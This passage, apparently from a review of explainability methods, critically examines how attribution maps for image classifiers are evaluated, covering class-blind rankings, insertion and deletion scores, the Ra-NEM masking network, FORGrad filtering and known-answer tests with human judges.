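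Testing only the predicted class can miss that an attribution method is class-blind, meaning that it ranks the parts of an image the same way for every class. Suppose an image consists of a dog patch, a cat patch and a grass patch, and the score for each animal is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 otherwise. A class-blind method ranks the patches dog, cat, grass for every class. Inserting them one at a time in that order gives scores of 1, 1 and 1 for "dog", which is perfect, but 0, 1 and 1 for "cat". If the predicted class is "dog" and we test only that class, we don't see the scores for "cat".

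Ruiz and colleagues' insertion results partly support this explanation. When the photographs contained several kinds of object, guided backpropagation lost its lead over the gradient on VGG16 but stayed ahead on ResNet-50. Using such photographs is therefore not enough to expose the problem if the test covers the explanation of only one class. Guided backpropagation fell behind on both networks only in the complementary test, which also uses the other classes.

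Muzellec and colleagues also ranked the methods by adding the first two measures and subtracting instability. Guided backpropagation ranked third before filtering. They ran the weight randomisation check only to confirm that filtering did not change which methods passed, so failing it did not lower a method's rank.

The score of 0.31 is good evidence that guided backpropagation finds pixels that matter for the predicted class, and does so better than the gradient. It does not provide any evidence that those pixels favour this class over another, which is needed to explain why the network chose "dog" instead of "cat".

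### Optimising the score directly

Srinivas and Fleuret remarked in 2019 that if an unambiguous measure of map quality existed, the best strategy would be to optimise it directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, from October 2026, does this for the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Its method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce the maps while the classifier stays fixed:

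1. The masking network receives the classifier's intermediate activations and gives every pixel a score.
2. The method picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring pixels, and replaces the rest with zeros, noise or a blurred copy of the image.
3. The classifier runs on the result, and training adjusts the masking network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted.

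Because k is random, the average of these probabilities estimates the area under the insertion curve. Choosing the top k pixels has no useful derivative, so training adds random noise to the scores and uses a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Training took about 12 minutes for ResNet50, and each map then needs only a forward pass.

On ResNet50, Ra-NEM scored 0.607 for insertion minus deletion, followed by RISE at 0.568. The study also compares Ra-NEM with gradient methods before and after applying FORGrad, which filters out high frequencies.

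| Method | Unfiltered, as listed beside FORGrad | With FORGrad | Unfiltered, in the full ResNet50 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.294 | 0.308 | 0.396 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 0.407 | 0.397 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.343 | 0.354 | 0.389 |

Grad-SHAP is a relative of integrated gradients that samples its baselines at random. The table's first column is labelled ResNet50, but its values are identical to the study's averages over four classifiers. If the filtered scores are for ResNet50 alone, they should be compared with the last column, and filtering made the gradient and Grad-SHAP worse. If the filtered scores are also averages, they should be compared with Ra-NEM's average, 0.494. Ra-NEM has the best score in both cases, but the table is not enough to conclude that filtering helped.

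The values also differ greatly from those of Muzellec and colleagues, who reported 0.18 for the gradient on ResNet50 with nominally the same measure. Scores from different studies are not comparable because network versions and test details vary.

Ra-NEM's result shows that a method can score well without tracing the classifier's computation from the output back to the pixels. Its masking network learns to predict which pixels will preserve the class. The maps also did well on a related test, which is based on finding the smallest removal that changes the predicted class. The network's predictions are useful information about the classifier, but they support a narrower claim than "these pixels produced the prediction".

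The training also covers less than the names "insertion" and "deletion" suggest. In the study's equations, deletion removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, whereas the deletion test from *RISE* removes the highest-ranked first. The study's deletion area is therefore 1 minus the insertion area when both use the same replacement values. As a result, Ra-NEM learns which pixels are sufficient for the prediction, but its training doesn't directly reward finding the necessary ones. In the example with a, b and c, it would learn to put a or b first, although removing either one changes nothing.

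Its lead depends on the replacement values too. On ConvNeXt, it beat RISE by 0.199 with zeros in place of the removed pixels, but by only 0.063 with a blurred copy. On VGG16, it came fifth with 0.395, behind RISE at 0.532. The study suggests that a network that predicts maps, rather than searching for the best map for each image, sometimes focuses on the wrong area.

Older methods may also benefit from resembling the tests. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that methods that perturb the image tend to do well because their objectives resemble the measures, as occlusion resembles deletion. But occlusion, which covers one region at a time, scored only 0.20 in their results, so resemblance does not guarantee a good score.

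### Tests with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building data for which they know what the network should use, as Yeh and colleagues did with their birds and frogs. To get a network that used only the captions, they replaced the picture in 60 percent of images with one from another class. They then showed 16 people maps from both networks and asked whether each network had used the picture or the caption.

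| Map | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map optimised for infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, and each method received only 32 answers, so the first three methods did no better than chance. Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity agrees with human judgement in this setting. That agreement comes almost entirely from the optimised map, which had an advantage because its changes removed exactly the left or right half of the image, and these halves were the two possible answers.

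The experiment also shows that the data alone do not determine which part of the input a network uses. When pictures and captions always matched, they were equally informative about the animal, but the network used only one of them. Yeh and colleagues found out which one by testing the trained network on each separately. The same caution applies to planting a region that does not help predict the label, as Kim and colleagues did with their random patch, because a network may still respond to it.

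A method can also pass a known-answer test and fail on the network we want to explain. Guided backpropagation passed Yona and Greenfeld's two-object test, but the network in that test did not need to respond strongly to the irrelevant object, whereas an ordinary classifier that recognises both zebras and elephants responds to both.
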